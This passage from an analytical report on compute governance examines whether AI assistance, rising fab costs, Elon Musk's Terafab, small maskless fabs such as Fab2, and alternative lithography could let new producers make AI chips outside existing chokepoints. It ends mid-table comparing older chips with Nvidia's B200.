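Yields start low and rise as engineers find the causes of defects. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that learning rates averaged 20% across seven generations of memory chips, which in studies of this kind means that costs fall by about a fifth each time a firm's cumulative output doubles. This alone doesn't mean that a newcomer with enough money could succeed just by running many wafers.

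In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that yields rose because engineers worked deliberately to raise them, not from volume alone. When a company introduced a new process, debugging it took engineers away from the older ones. Companies lost some of what they had learned whenever they moved a process, though less if the new site was nearby and had identical equipment. According to Appleyard and colleagues, fabs that began with many defects struggled to catch up with those that began with few, especially at the finest feature sizes of the time.

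Bohn's study shows why even good engineers learn slowly. The usual experiment is to split a batch of about 25 wafers at one step, give half the old recipe and half the new, then run the whole batch through the rest of the fab and compare yields. But most improvements after the first year are small, between 0.5% and 3%, and they are hard to detect because yields also vary for many other reasons.

Bohn simulated thousands of such experiments using the yields of individual wafers from five plants. With a full batch, engineers would miss a real 3% improvement between 18.5% and 40.5% of the time, depending on the plant, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, they would need between 41 and 630 batches. One plant would need 148, or about seven weeks of a typical product's entire output.

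Those plants are more than thirty years old, and modern ones probably measure and control their processes much better. Still, the obstacle Bohn describes is statistical, and it would affect an AI system reading the results as much as a human. It also favours established companies, because a well-controlled fab gets clearer experimental results and so improves faster.

### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

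Lam Research, which makes etching machines, used a simulated game to test how much of this work an algorithm could take over (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A recipe consisted of values for 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and for each recipe the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each attempt cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 for every batch of recipes. The player who met all the targets at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets.

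Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The engineers competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Each version played 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no built-in knowledge of etching.

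Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one of the others finish and stopped the rest at $105,000 to save computing time. The algorithms did much better when the best engineer chose the first settings to try, then gave them the results and a narrower range of settings to search.

| Player | Cost to reach the target | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 | One engineer's result |
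| Algorithm alone | $739,000 | The single run allowed to finish |
| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 | Median of 100 runs |

The timing of the handover mattered because people were good at finding the right region, while the algorithms were good at meeting six tight targets at once. If the engineer stopped too early, the algorithm was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. If the engineer continued too long, money was spent on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

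The algorithms were handicapped because they could not use the pictures and, after the opening, tried only one recipe per batch, at $2,000 a recipe, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 a recipe. On the other hand, the simulator left out much of the variability that makes a real fab hard to learn from. The result dates from March 2023, when the algorithms' main weakness was that they began with no knowledge of plasma. A current language model has at least been trained on published literature on etching, so it could probably make some of the expert's opening moves. Kanarik and colleagues proposed giving algorithms such knowledge, but they expected process engineers to keep needing new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most.

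Algorithms have also worked on real equipment, though on simpler problems. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an algorithm that adjusted four settings in a laboratory to grow better gallium oxide films. The researchers worked out a rule from its results, and a person who followed the rule without machine learning nearly matched the algorithm's best film in 58 runs. In this case automation produced know-how that people could write down and pass on. But a fab has far more to adjust, with roughly 1,000 interacting control variables even in Bohn's day.

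Commercial fabs use machine learning too. According to *Quality and Me (Part I)* (Baudin, 2025), TSMC advertises it as part of its work on yields, but we can't tell from advertising how much it helps.

### What AI engineers could change

In the optimistic case, a program could search all the data that fabs already collect and find the equivalent of Collins's transformer, a detail that affects the result but that nobody has thought to check. Simulation could replace some experiments, since each simulated etch in the Lam study took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, whereas a real one costs more than a thousand dollars. A company could also run millions of copies of an AI engineer, which would not tire and could immediately share whatever one of them learned. This would end the shortage of engineers that Hatch and Mowery describe.

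*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops in which AI helps to build better AI. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip-production loop, robots build and run more fabs.

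Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would keep accelerating by itself, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. Its main evidence is that each doubling of hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. But that research included laboratories and test wafers as well as thinking, and Forethought acknowledges that more thinking alone would achieve less.

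Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research later than software. Individual specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it from master to apprentice, so training data is hard to get. The work is also more varied than software, and checking it requires physical experiments. Even then, each improvement takes months to install in fabs, which need more months to make a useful number of chips.

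Simulation doesn't remove the need for data either. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shapes that etching produces, mentions an earlier neural network with an average error just under 15%, which is useful for planning but too rough for final settings. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* explains that detailed physical models are slow, so manufacturers often use simpler ones fitted to experimental results. A newcomer would need many such results before its simulator was useful, and established fabs guard theirs closely. Bohn, for example, had to disguise the yields in his study to publish it.

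### When thinking is free but wafers are slow

Suppose a new fab needs 30 rounds of experiments to reach a useful yield. In each round, engineers spend four weeks studying the last results and planning the next test, and then the wafers spend ten weeks in the fab. These numbers are invented to help show what AI would have to improve.

| Case | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 30 × (4 + 10) weeks | 420 weeks, about 8 years |
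| AI that needs no time to think | 30 × 10 weeks | 300 weeks, nearly 6 years |
| The same AI, needing half as many rounds | 15 × 10 weeks | 150 weeks, nearly 3 years |
| The same, with 10 of the 15 rounds on one-week partial tests | (5 × 10) + (10 × 1) weeks | 60 weeks, just over a year |

Even if AI made the thinking instant, learning would be only 1.4 times faster, because wafers would still spend ten weeks in the fab. Larger gains come from choosing experiments well enough that fewer are needed, and from testing single steps without sending wafers through the whole process.

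Halving the rounds is plausible, since the best combination of engineer and algorithm halved the cost in the Lam game, though only for one simulated step. The last row is more doubtful because partial tests can show whether an etch works but not how it will affect later steps. Appleyard and colleagues found that even familiar steps often behaved unexpectedly when engineers combined them with new ones. A fab can run several experiments at once, but they need the same machines, and each needs many wafers when results are noisy.

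If AI could achieve everything in the last row, an eight-year barrier would shrink to about one year, which would matter a great deal to an overseer counting on the delay. But there is still little evidence for a change of that size, and better reasoning alone would not produce it.

### Help with hands-on work

Some know-how can't be learned from data, because someone has to install, adjust and repair the machines. When TSMC's Arizona site got off to a difficult start, it was short of skilled staff to install advanced equipment, according to Fortune (2024). The best evidence on whether AI can coach people through unfamiliar physical work comes from biology.

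*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody showed either group how to use the equipment, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

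Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI help also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands.

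The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is already a poor guide to what current models can do. Some of the failures were errors of reasoning rather than dexterity, such as when the models suggested wrong DNA sequences, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. AI could also be more useful in fabs than in biology laboratories, because fab workers are trained and machines do most of the handling. The trial's lesson for fabs is that the models scored high on biology tests but gave only modest help at the bench. A claim that AI will replace experienced fab technicians therefore needs evidence from people working on fab equipment.

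### Who would benefit first

Even if AI greatly speeds up process development, it will not necessarily spread chipmaking to more companies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would probably gain first, because they have the records to train AI on and the fabs to test its suggestions in. Forethought expects that in an AI boom driven by better software and chip technology, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have considerable influence, because further progress would depend on their companies.

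But a newcomer could weaken compute governance without catching up with TSMC. It only needs to make enough chips that are good enough to train powerful models, and AI could help it do this sooner even if the leaders moved further ahead. It would still have to learn in a working fab, with machines, a steady supply of wafers and months of trial production. An overseer could notice these long before the yield was high enough to matter.

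The know-how might become harder to protect. Today a rival has to recruit experienced engineers one at a time and wait while they train others. If a chipmaker trained an AI system on decades of its own process data, much of that know-how would be in files that a thief could copy in an afternoon.

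## The rising cost of a chip factory

A newcomer with the right machines and experienced engineers would still have to pay for a fab, which now costs tens of billions of dollars. The price has been rising for more than fifty years and has driven most chip companies away from the newest process nodes. But cost can fail as a barrier, because a government that wants chips badly enough can accept the losses.

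### Rock's law

Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2025), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. The rule is probably later than the blog's date of about 1965, because Intel did not exist until 1968. In *5 Commandments*, Ross (2003) gives it as a rule about the cost of chipmaking tools rather than whole factories.

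The price of tools did rise at least that fast at first. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first factory in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. A thousandfold rise in about 29 years would mean that the price doubled every three years.

A whole fab cost about $4 million around 1970, according to Brian Potter's essay *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, which appears in a forum post by Nenni. Later figures come from trade reports collected in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010), the construction magazine ENR, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. The fourth column shows what a fab would have cost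 if the price had doubled every four years from 1970.

| Year | Fab | Reported cost | Cost by Rock's law | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Leading fab | $4 million | $4 million | Nenni |
| 1995 | Plants under construction | Over $2 billion | $0.3 billion | Moore |
| 2003 | Leading fab | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | Kiel University |
| 2005 | Intel Fab 32 | $3 billion | $1.7 billion | Kiel University |
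| 2010 | Leading fab | $3–5 billion | $4 billion | MIT Technology Review |
| 2021 | Intel Fabs 52 and 62 | $10 billion each | $28 billion | ENR |
| 2024 | Samsung, Taylor, Texas | $25 billion | $46 billion | Nenni |
| 2026 | TSMC, Texas (proposed) | $22.6 billion | $66 billion | Tom's Hardware |

From 1970 to TSMC's Texas plan, the cost of a chip factory doubled every four and a half years on average, which is close to the law's rate. But the growth was uneven. Costs doubled about every three years until 1995, rose little for the next fifteen years, and have climbed again since.

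The fabs in the table also differ in size. In 2010 a conference speaker predicted that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, objected that such forecasts don't account for how many wafers a fab can process. Toshiba's new memory fab cost $8.5 billion but could process 240,000 wafers a month, which is equivalent to $3.5 billion for a standard capacity of 100,000 wafers a month.

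Moore's 1995 estimates allow a fairer comparison because they were for a plant that processes about 5,000 wafers a week, or nearly 22,000 a month. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm production unit handling 20,000 wafers a month now costs $25–35 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, that is 12 to 18 times as much as in 1995, a doubling roughly every eight years. Each wafer now also has more than twice the area. For plants that process a similar number of wafers, costs since 1995 have risen only about half as fast as Rock's law implies.

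Moore expected money to eventually limit technical progress in chips, because factory costs could not outgrow the industry's revenue for long. He calculated that if the industry kept growing at its historical rate, it would make up the whole world economy by the middle of this century, so its revenue growth had to slow.

### What the money buys

According to TSMC's application for a tax break on its Texas fab, buildings and other property would cost $8.6 billion, or 38% of the total. The other 62% would go to machinery and equipment, which includes the power, cleanroom, water and gas systems as well as the chipmaking tools. The application does not list a separate cost for the tools.

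Finer patterns raise a fab's tool costs because each tool has to be more precise and the fab needs more of them. According to the consulting firm BCG, each major new node has historically needed 5–15% more mask layers, the layers of a chip that each need their own printed pattern. At 10% a time, five new nodes add about 60%, so a fab has to buy extra tools to maintain its output. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* names lithography machines as the largest equipment cost. BCG expected the newest EUV machines to cost about twice as much as earlier ones, which were more than $150 million each. A fab can use multiple patterning instead, but it then needs more machines for the extra exposures.

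A fab with more tools needs a larger building. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical Intel fab has 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, and three of its four floors support the cleanroom. EUV machines are heavy enough to need a reinforced structure. Newer chips also need cleaner air, because a particle too small to harm an older chip can ruin their finer patterns.

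More steps also use more water, gas and electricity. TSMC's Phoenix campus will reportedly need about 1.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, once the company has built all its planned fabs there, according to a utility filing.

TSMC's application does not include process research because the company pays for it separately. TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on capital investment and 40–60% or more on capital investment and research combined, according to an article quoted by Conversable Economist. That suggests research takes very roughly a tenth of revenue. TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were running at about $155 billion a year, so a tenth would be around $15 billion, more than the yearly revenue of Samsung's foundry business. A company can save money by building a smaller fab, but developing a 2 nm process costs about as much for a thousand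 wafers as for a million.

Finer patterns barely affect the labour cost of running a fab. BCG expected this cost to stay fairly stable because leading fabs are already highly automated.

### Why small producers drop out

A company recovers the price of a fab by charging part of it to every wafer, and accountants call that charge depreciation. New Electronics reports that it dominates the cost of a chip during a fab's first five years. Suppose a fab costs $28 billion and processes 50,000 wafers a month. Over five years it makes three million wafers, so each one has to carry

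$28 billion ÷ (50,000 × 60 months) ≈ $9,300

Brian Krzanich, then head of manufacturing at Intel, told MIT Technology Review that "the most expensive thing on the planet is a half-empty fab." A fab's fixed costs are spread over the wafers it processes, so if it processed a tenth as many, it would have to recover ten times as much of those costs from each one.

The $28 billion now looks too low for that output. Tom's Hardware estimates that a fab costing about as much processes only 20,000 wafers a month, which at least doubles the depreciation per wafer. The last column divides each wafer's depreciation among 40 working AI chips, about what a process with few defects yields when each chip is 8 cm².

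| Fab | Cost | Wafers a month | Depreciation per wafer | Per working AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook example | $28 billion | 50,000 | $9,300 | $230 |
| The same fab, nearly idle | $28 billion | 5,000 | $93,000 | $2,300 |
| 2 nm unit, estimate of 2026 | $25–35 billion | 20,000 | $21,000–29,000 | $520–730 |

The tenfold penalty is an upper limit for a small producer, which would not buy a full-size fab and leave it idle. But it could not cut its costs to a tenth, because it would need at least one of every kind of tool, including those it used for only a few minutes a day, and a new set of masks for every chip design, however few wafers it printed. Some designers of small fabs want to avoid masks by writing patterns directly onto the wafer.

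The effect of the penalty depends on what the fab makes. A wafer holds over 600 working phone processors, so the nearly idle fab has to charge almost $150 for each one instead of $15, which would wipe out the profit on most of them. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so an extra $2,000 is easier to absorb. Depreciation is a strong barrier to small firms entering the ordinary chip business, but it would not by itself stop someone who only wanted AI chips.

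### How most companies left

Companies responded to these costs by giving up their own fabs and hiring foundries. A foundry combines the orders of many customers, so it can keep its machines busy and spread the cost of research. Each company that switched gave the foundries more orders and made it harder for a company with its own half-empty fab to compete.

During the technology slump of the early 2000s, Fortune reported that Motorola intended to stop making chips and that AMD was short of cash. Intel kept investing, and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, predicted that the industry would split into "a handful of leaders and lots of followers." Industry counts usually list more than twenty companies making chips at the 130 nm node of that period. AMD spun off its fabs as GlobalFoundries in 2009, and GlobalFoundries stopped work on 7 nm in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are left at 2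 nm.

Few companies can afford a $25 billion fab, which costs $5 billion a year when spread over five years. A company that puts 30–50% of its revenue into capital spending, as TSMC does, needs roughly $10–17 billion in yearly sales to afford one such fab with no other capital spending. Samsung's foundry business and SMIC each sell about $12 billion a year at current rates, so they are near the minimum. Samsung can also draw on its memory business, and SMIC on the Chinese state.

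### Terafab

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a joint project to bring Tesla and SpaceX into chipmaking at a reported price of $20 billion. The plan was to make logic chips, memory and masks, and to package and test the chips, in a single building in Austin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. Musk had earlier spoken of starting with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*.

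The main plant is now planned for Grimes County, northwest of Houston, while Austin keeps a research fab. In a May filing in the county, SpaceX said it would invest $55 billion and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The larger sum would cover up to four phases, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* The commitment so far is much smaller. Kite (2026), in *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*, reports $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs for the announced plant.

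Work on this first phase seems to have begun in the autumn. Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted it as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) reports that in early December the company was still filing permits for a construction period that runs to the end of 2028. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for a first test chip from Austin and the third quarter of 2028 for mass production.

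That schedule is hard to believe. Mass production would begin less than two years after construction started and before it was due to end, while Intel allows three to five years just to build a fab. TSMC, which has far more experience, would start building in Texas in 2027 and begin production in 2031. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein told Business Insider that a new customer probably has to wait a couple of years for ASML's machines.

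The budget is also too small for the planned output. Capacity for 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion, so the $16.8 billion phase would buy capacity for roughly 10,000 to 13,000. Musk's original goal of 100,000 wafers a month would cost $125–175 billion, more than the highest figure in the filing. A million a month would cost well over a trillion dollars unless Terafab finds a much cheaper way to build fabs.

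So far, Terafab is more a sign of how concentrated chipmaking is than a threat to that concentration. Although Musk has some of the world's richest companies behind him, he still needs ASML's machines and has turned to Intel for manufacturing expertise. He has also discussed a partnership with TSMC, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that TSMC would have to run any such fab. Musk insists that his own companies will run it, though TSMC might lease parts of it. If Terafab succeeds, anyone overseeing chip production will have a fourth company to watch, but the new plant will be one of the largest buildings in the world, in a country that already controls chip exports.

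Terafab could still make chips harder to count. An overseer can now compare the records of the separate companies that design, print, package and buy AI chips. Terafab would do nearly all of this itself and deliver the chips to its owners, so an overseer would have few outside records to compare with Terafab's. Musk also wants to put most of the chips in orbit, where nobody could inspect them after launch.

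### Why the law may not last

Extrapolations of chipmaking costs have often been wrong. In 1978 an Intel manager made a forecast of tool prices that was fairly accurate for a while, but he also predicted a single tool costing more than $1 billion, which never arrived, according to Chip History's *Equipment is going to get expensive*. If a fab costs $30 billion today, Rock's law implies that one will cost almost $1 trillion in 2046. At the slower pace since 1995, it would cost about $170 billion. Only a handful of companies or governments could pay even the lower price.

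Both figures are for the leading fab in 2046, but by then a chip good enough to train a dangerous model may be several generations old. The cost of a given amount of computing has fallen even as fabs became more expensive. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) shows that the cost per transistor declined because newer fabs produced so many more of them. Some companies avoid the leading edge and buy older fabs second-hand, according to EmbeddedRelated. Rock's law can therefore hold while many more producers become able to afford to make last decade's AI chips.

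If transistors stopped shrinking, the leading fab would become an old design. Tool prices would probably fall as suppliers perfected the same machines and used ones came onto the market, so more companies could afford to catch up. But they would compete with companies whose fabs were already paid for, such as TSMC, which could sell wafers without charging any depreciation while a newcomer had to recover $20,000 or more on each. The number of chipmakers would probably rise slowly, and mostly where governments helped.

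Robots would not make fabs much cheaper unless they could also make the tools, including lithography machines. A consultant's model for TSMC's Texas fab has 18,000 construction workers on the site at the peak. If robots halved the cost of the buildings, they would save $4.3 billion, or 19% of the total. Even halving the cost of everything would undo only one doubling, which takes four years under Rock's law or about eight at the pace since 1995. This might let a few more large companies build fabs, but not hundreds of small ones.

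Some governments already fund fabs regardless of profit, which changes the economics of building one. The United States offers a 35% tax credit on qualifying fab costs, and India has covered as much as half the cost of some projects, according to BCG. These subsidies have mostly gone to established companies, so they spread fabs across more countries without adding many chipmakers. China goes further by supporting its own chipmakers when they can't compete on cost.

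Suppose a government paid $28 billion for a fab that processed only 5,000 wafers a month, almost certainly more than so small a plant would cost. Depreciation would be $5.6 billion a year. With 40 working chips per wafer, the fab would make 2.4 million AI chips a year, if it could get the memory to go with them. If defects left only one or two working chips per wafer, it would still make nearly 100,000 a year, at almost $60,000 each in depreciation alone. No company could run such a business, but those chips would be enough for frontier training. Many governments could afford $5.6 billion a year, but far fewer could also get ASML's machines and people who know how to run them.

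## Small chip factories that write patterns directly

Some engineers want to replace the $25 billion fab with one that fits in a room. Most of their designs draw the circuit pattern straight onto the silicon, without masks. If such a fab could make useful AI chips, neither ASML's monopoly nor the price of a modern fab would limit who could have one. The best-known attempt is by Fab2, an American start-up called Atomic Semi until July 2026. Its co-founder, Sam Zeloof, first made chips in his parents' garage.

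### From a garage to Fab2

Zeloof began at 17 in New Jersey and learned the methods from old books and patents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits*. His first chip, in 2018, had six transistors. His next had 100, with gates 10 micrometres long, according to Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021). He made twelve copies of it. One worked fully, and a few others were at least 80% functional.

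By early 2022 Sam Zeloof had put 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon, about half as many as in Intel's first microprocessor. McLellan (2022), in *Sam Zeloof*, describes the equipment as homemade or second-hand, including a conference-room projector modified to print patterns and a broken $250,000 electron microscope that Zeloof bought for $1,000 and repaired. He had no cleanroom and acknowledged that yield and repeatability suffered.

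Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* credits him with making features as small as about 300 nm, but the gates in the circuits that Hackaday and McLellan describe were more than 30 times as long. Printing a 300 nm line is much easier than making a working transistor of that size, which requires aligning several layers accurately. Even 300 nm transistors would only match commercial chips of the mid-1990s.

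Zeloof founded the company in October 2022 with Jim Keller, who had designed processors at AMD, Apple and Tesla. According to Clarke's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran*, they planned to make prototypes and small batches within hours, whereas a foundry can take months. Fab2 designs its own tools, from pumps and valves to lithography machines. It now wants to mass-produce whole fabs in what it calls a "fab fab".

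It is unclear how much of this exists. According to Tom's Hardware, Fab2 has a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot site for the fab fab in nearby Lockhart. SUN MEDIA's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026) reports that the Austin American-Statesman could not confirm either site. State filings showed a $3.9 million conversion of about 13,500 square feet of an Austin warehouse, due for completion in February 2027. Lockhart's economic development director said that Fab2 had no plant there and had never contacted her office. The sites may still exist, since a company can lease a building without filing renovation plans, but they can't yet be counted as working factories.

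The job site Simplify reports that Fab2 raised $500 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.7 billion, although it had not disclosed any yields, revenue or shipped fabs. The $500 million is about 3% of the price that Kite reports for the first Terafab plant. It could pay for many experiments, and perhaps for a fab that makes simple chips quickly. So far, Zeloof has shown that one talented person can make simple circuits with cheap equipment, but Fab2 has not shown that it or its customers can make complex ones.

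### Minimal Fab and open university fabs

Japan has a more mature small fab called Minimal Fab, which the national research institute AIST developed with Japanese toolmakers. Its machines are about 30 centimetres wide, and each processes one half-inch wafer at a time. Sealed capsules carry the wafer between machines, so the line doesn't need a cleanroom. A projector prints patterns without a mask. AIST's target price for a line was around 500 million yen, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a large fab.

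Minimal Fab suits sensors and other simple devices made in small numbers. The features it makes are usually micrometres wide, and an 8 cm² AI chip would have more than six times the area of its wafer. Low output is a problem even for simple chips. Texas Instruments' *Richardson, Texas* says that the company's two conventional fabs there will make more than 100 million analog chips a day. If a small fab finished one chip a minute, it would take about 70,000 such fabs to match them.

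University projects make the knowledge easier to obtain. Students at Carnegie Mellon, where Zeloof studied, run the Hacker Fab and publish designs for homemade chipmaking tools. The transistors they make are also micrometres in size. Other universities rent out time on professional electron-beam machines that can draw lines about 10 nm wide, but they buy the machines from specialist companies and use them to make a few experimental devices.

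### Why an electron beam is slow

An electron-beam writer works in a vacuum. Magnetic lenses focus the beam into a tiny spot, and electric or magnetic fields steer it across the wafer while a computer switches the beam on and off. The electrons change the resist wherever they land, so a chemical developer can then dissolve either the exposed or the unexposed parts. An engineer can change the design just by loading a new file. Fab2 seems to have chosen this method. Atomic Semi's job advertisement listed electron-beam writers among its laboratory equipment, and Tom's Hardware identifies their slowness as the main constraint on the company's approach.

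Each exposed part of the resist needs a certain electric charge per square centimetre, called the dose. The writing time is therefore the dose multiplied by the exposed area and divided by the beam current. Suppose the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, or 353 cm², the dose is 100 microcoulombs per cm², and the beam carries 100 nanoamperes:

100 µC/cm² × 353 cm² ÷ 100 nA ≈ 353,000 seconds, or about 4.1 days

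That is for one layer and excludes the time needed to move the wafer. An EUV machine that processes 230 wafers an hour could expose more than 22,000 in the same time.

The slow writing speed hardly matters for prototypes. A 1 cm² chip needs about eight minutes per layer, so one machine could write twenty layers in under three hours. An 8 cm² AI chip with 70 layers would take a little over three days, so one machine could write about 110 a year. A government would need about 900 machines to make 100,000 a year, before allowing for defects. At a few million dollars each, the machines might cost less than a modern fab.

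A 100-nanoampere beam is generally too wide for the finest patterns, because electrons repel each other and a stronger current makes a wider spot. Fine research patterns often use about 1 nanoampere. At that current, writing just ten layers of the AI chip would take one machine 46 days, and 100,000 chips a year would require more than 12,000 machines.

A more sensitive resist would need a lower dose, but random variation in the number of electrons would then begin to spoil the pattern. At 100 microcoulombs per cm², about 620 electrons land on a square 10 nm wide, and that number varies by about 4%. At a tenth of the dose, only 62 land and the variation is 13%, which makes the edges of lines ragged.

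### Thousands of beams

SemiWiki forum member Xebec paraphrases an interview in which Keller suggested that Fab2's method could be useful for more than prototypes if it printed fast enough. One way to print faster is to write with many beams at once. If each beam still carries 100 nanoamperes and the beams divide the wafer evenly, the time to write the same layer falls as follows.

| Number of beams | Writing time for one layer |
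|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 days |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 35 seconds |
| 22,600 | 16 seconds, the same as the EUV machine |

These times assume that all the beams can keep their full current without disturbing each other, because adding beams speeds up writing only if the total current also rises. Existing machines are far from achieving this. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells writers with about 262,000 beams, which chipmakers use to produce masks. Together the beams carry only about 1 microampere, ten times the current of the single beam in the example, so they would need about ten hours to write the layer.

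The machine also has to receive the pattern fast enough. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion 10 nm squares, so even at one bit per square, each layer requires nearly 90 terabytes of data. To write a layer in 16 seconds, the machine would have to read about 45 trillion bits a second and switch thousands of beams without mistakes.

The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried to do this, with a design for 13,000 beams that would process ten wafers an hour. It went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. The Californian company Multibeam now sells a machine that writes with several separate electron columns and has announced the foundry SkyWater as its first customer, but its machines are meant for small batches and special jobs. A successful multi-beam tool would add a lithography supplier for an overseer to watch, but it would not let just anyone make chips, because building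 thousands of accurate beams is itself a specialist industry.

### Stamps and accelerators

Nanoimprint lithography avoids complicated optics and the slow writing of each wafer. A machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine lifts the template away. An electron beam still has to write the template, but only once, because the template can then stamp many wafers. At a beam current of 1 nanoampere, writing the template for one layer of an 8 cm² chip takes less than five days.

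Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023 and claims that it can print 14 nm lines, which it considers sufficient for the 5 nm node. In 2024 it delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. The delivery doesn't show that the machine can make advanced processors with a good yield, and no company has announced that it makes leading processors this way. A dust particle caught under the template can damage it and put the same fault in every later chip. The template's features also have to be as small as those on the finished chip, whereas the features on a standard EUV mask are four times as large.

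For now, nanoimprint adds Canon as a supplier, which is subject to Japanese export law. Later it could weaken the chokepoint more than the other methods in this section, because a rival could copy the machine without tin plasma or Zeiss's mirrors. The rival would still need precise stages, good templates and all the other equipment in a fab.

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, wants to print patterns with X-rays from a particle accelerator. SiliconANGLE's *Substrate raises $100M to do the impossible and reinvent the chipmaking industry* (2025) reports that the company raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and In-Q-Tel, which invests for American intelligence agencies. Substrate has published images of fine patterns in resist, but there is no independent report of a working chip. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the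 1980s and 1990s and gave up, partly because the masks were hard to make and partly because ordinary lithography kept improving.

Substrate's effect on control would depend on whether it sells chips or chipmaking tools. The investment research firm Sacra describes both as possible sources of income and reports that the company aims to produce chips at large scale by 2028. If Substrate only makes chips for customers, an overseer will have one more chipmaker to watch. If it sells the tools, it will compete with ASML, and buyers that ASML cannot supply might turn to Substrate, though American export law would still apply.

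xLight, another Californian company, would leave ASML's position almost untouched. It is developing a free-electron laser, in which magnets make fast electrons wiggle and give off EUV light, to replace the tin-droplet source in ASML's machines. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to provide up to $150 million. That shows political support rather than independent proof that the source works in a fab. The machines would still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors, and since xLight wants one large accelerator to feed several machines, its source suits big fabs better than small ones.

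### How good a chip must be to matter for AI

A small fab does not have to match TSMC if its owner can use many older chips instead of one new one. Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, is a useful benchmark, though it is no longer the newest AI chip. The next table shows how many older chips would match its peak arithmetic speed, based on the manufacturers' specifications. The electricity costs are for chips running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

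| Chip | Process node | Chips needed | Power | Electricity per year | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 1 | 1 kW | $700 | 8 TB/s |
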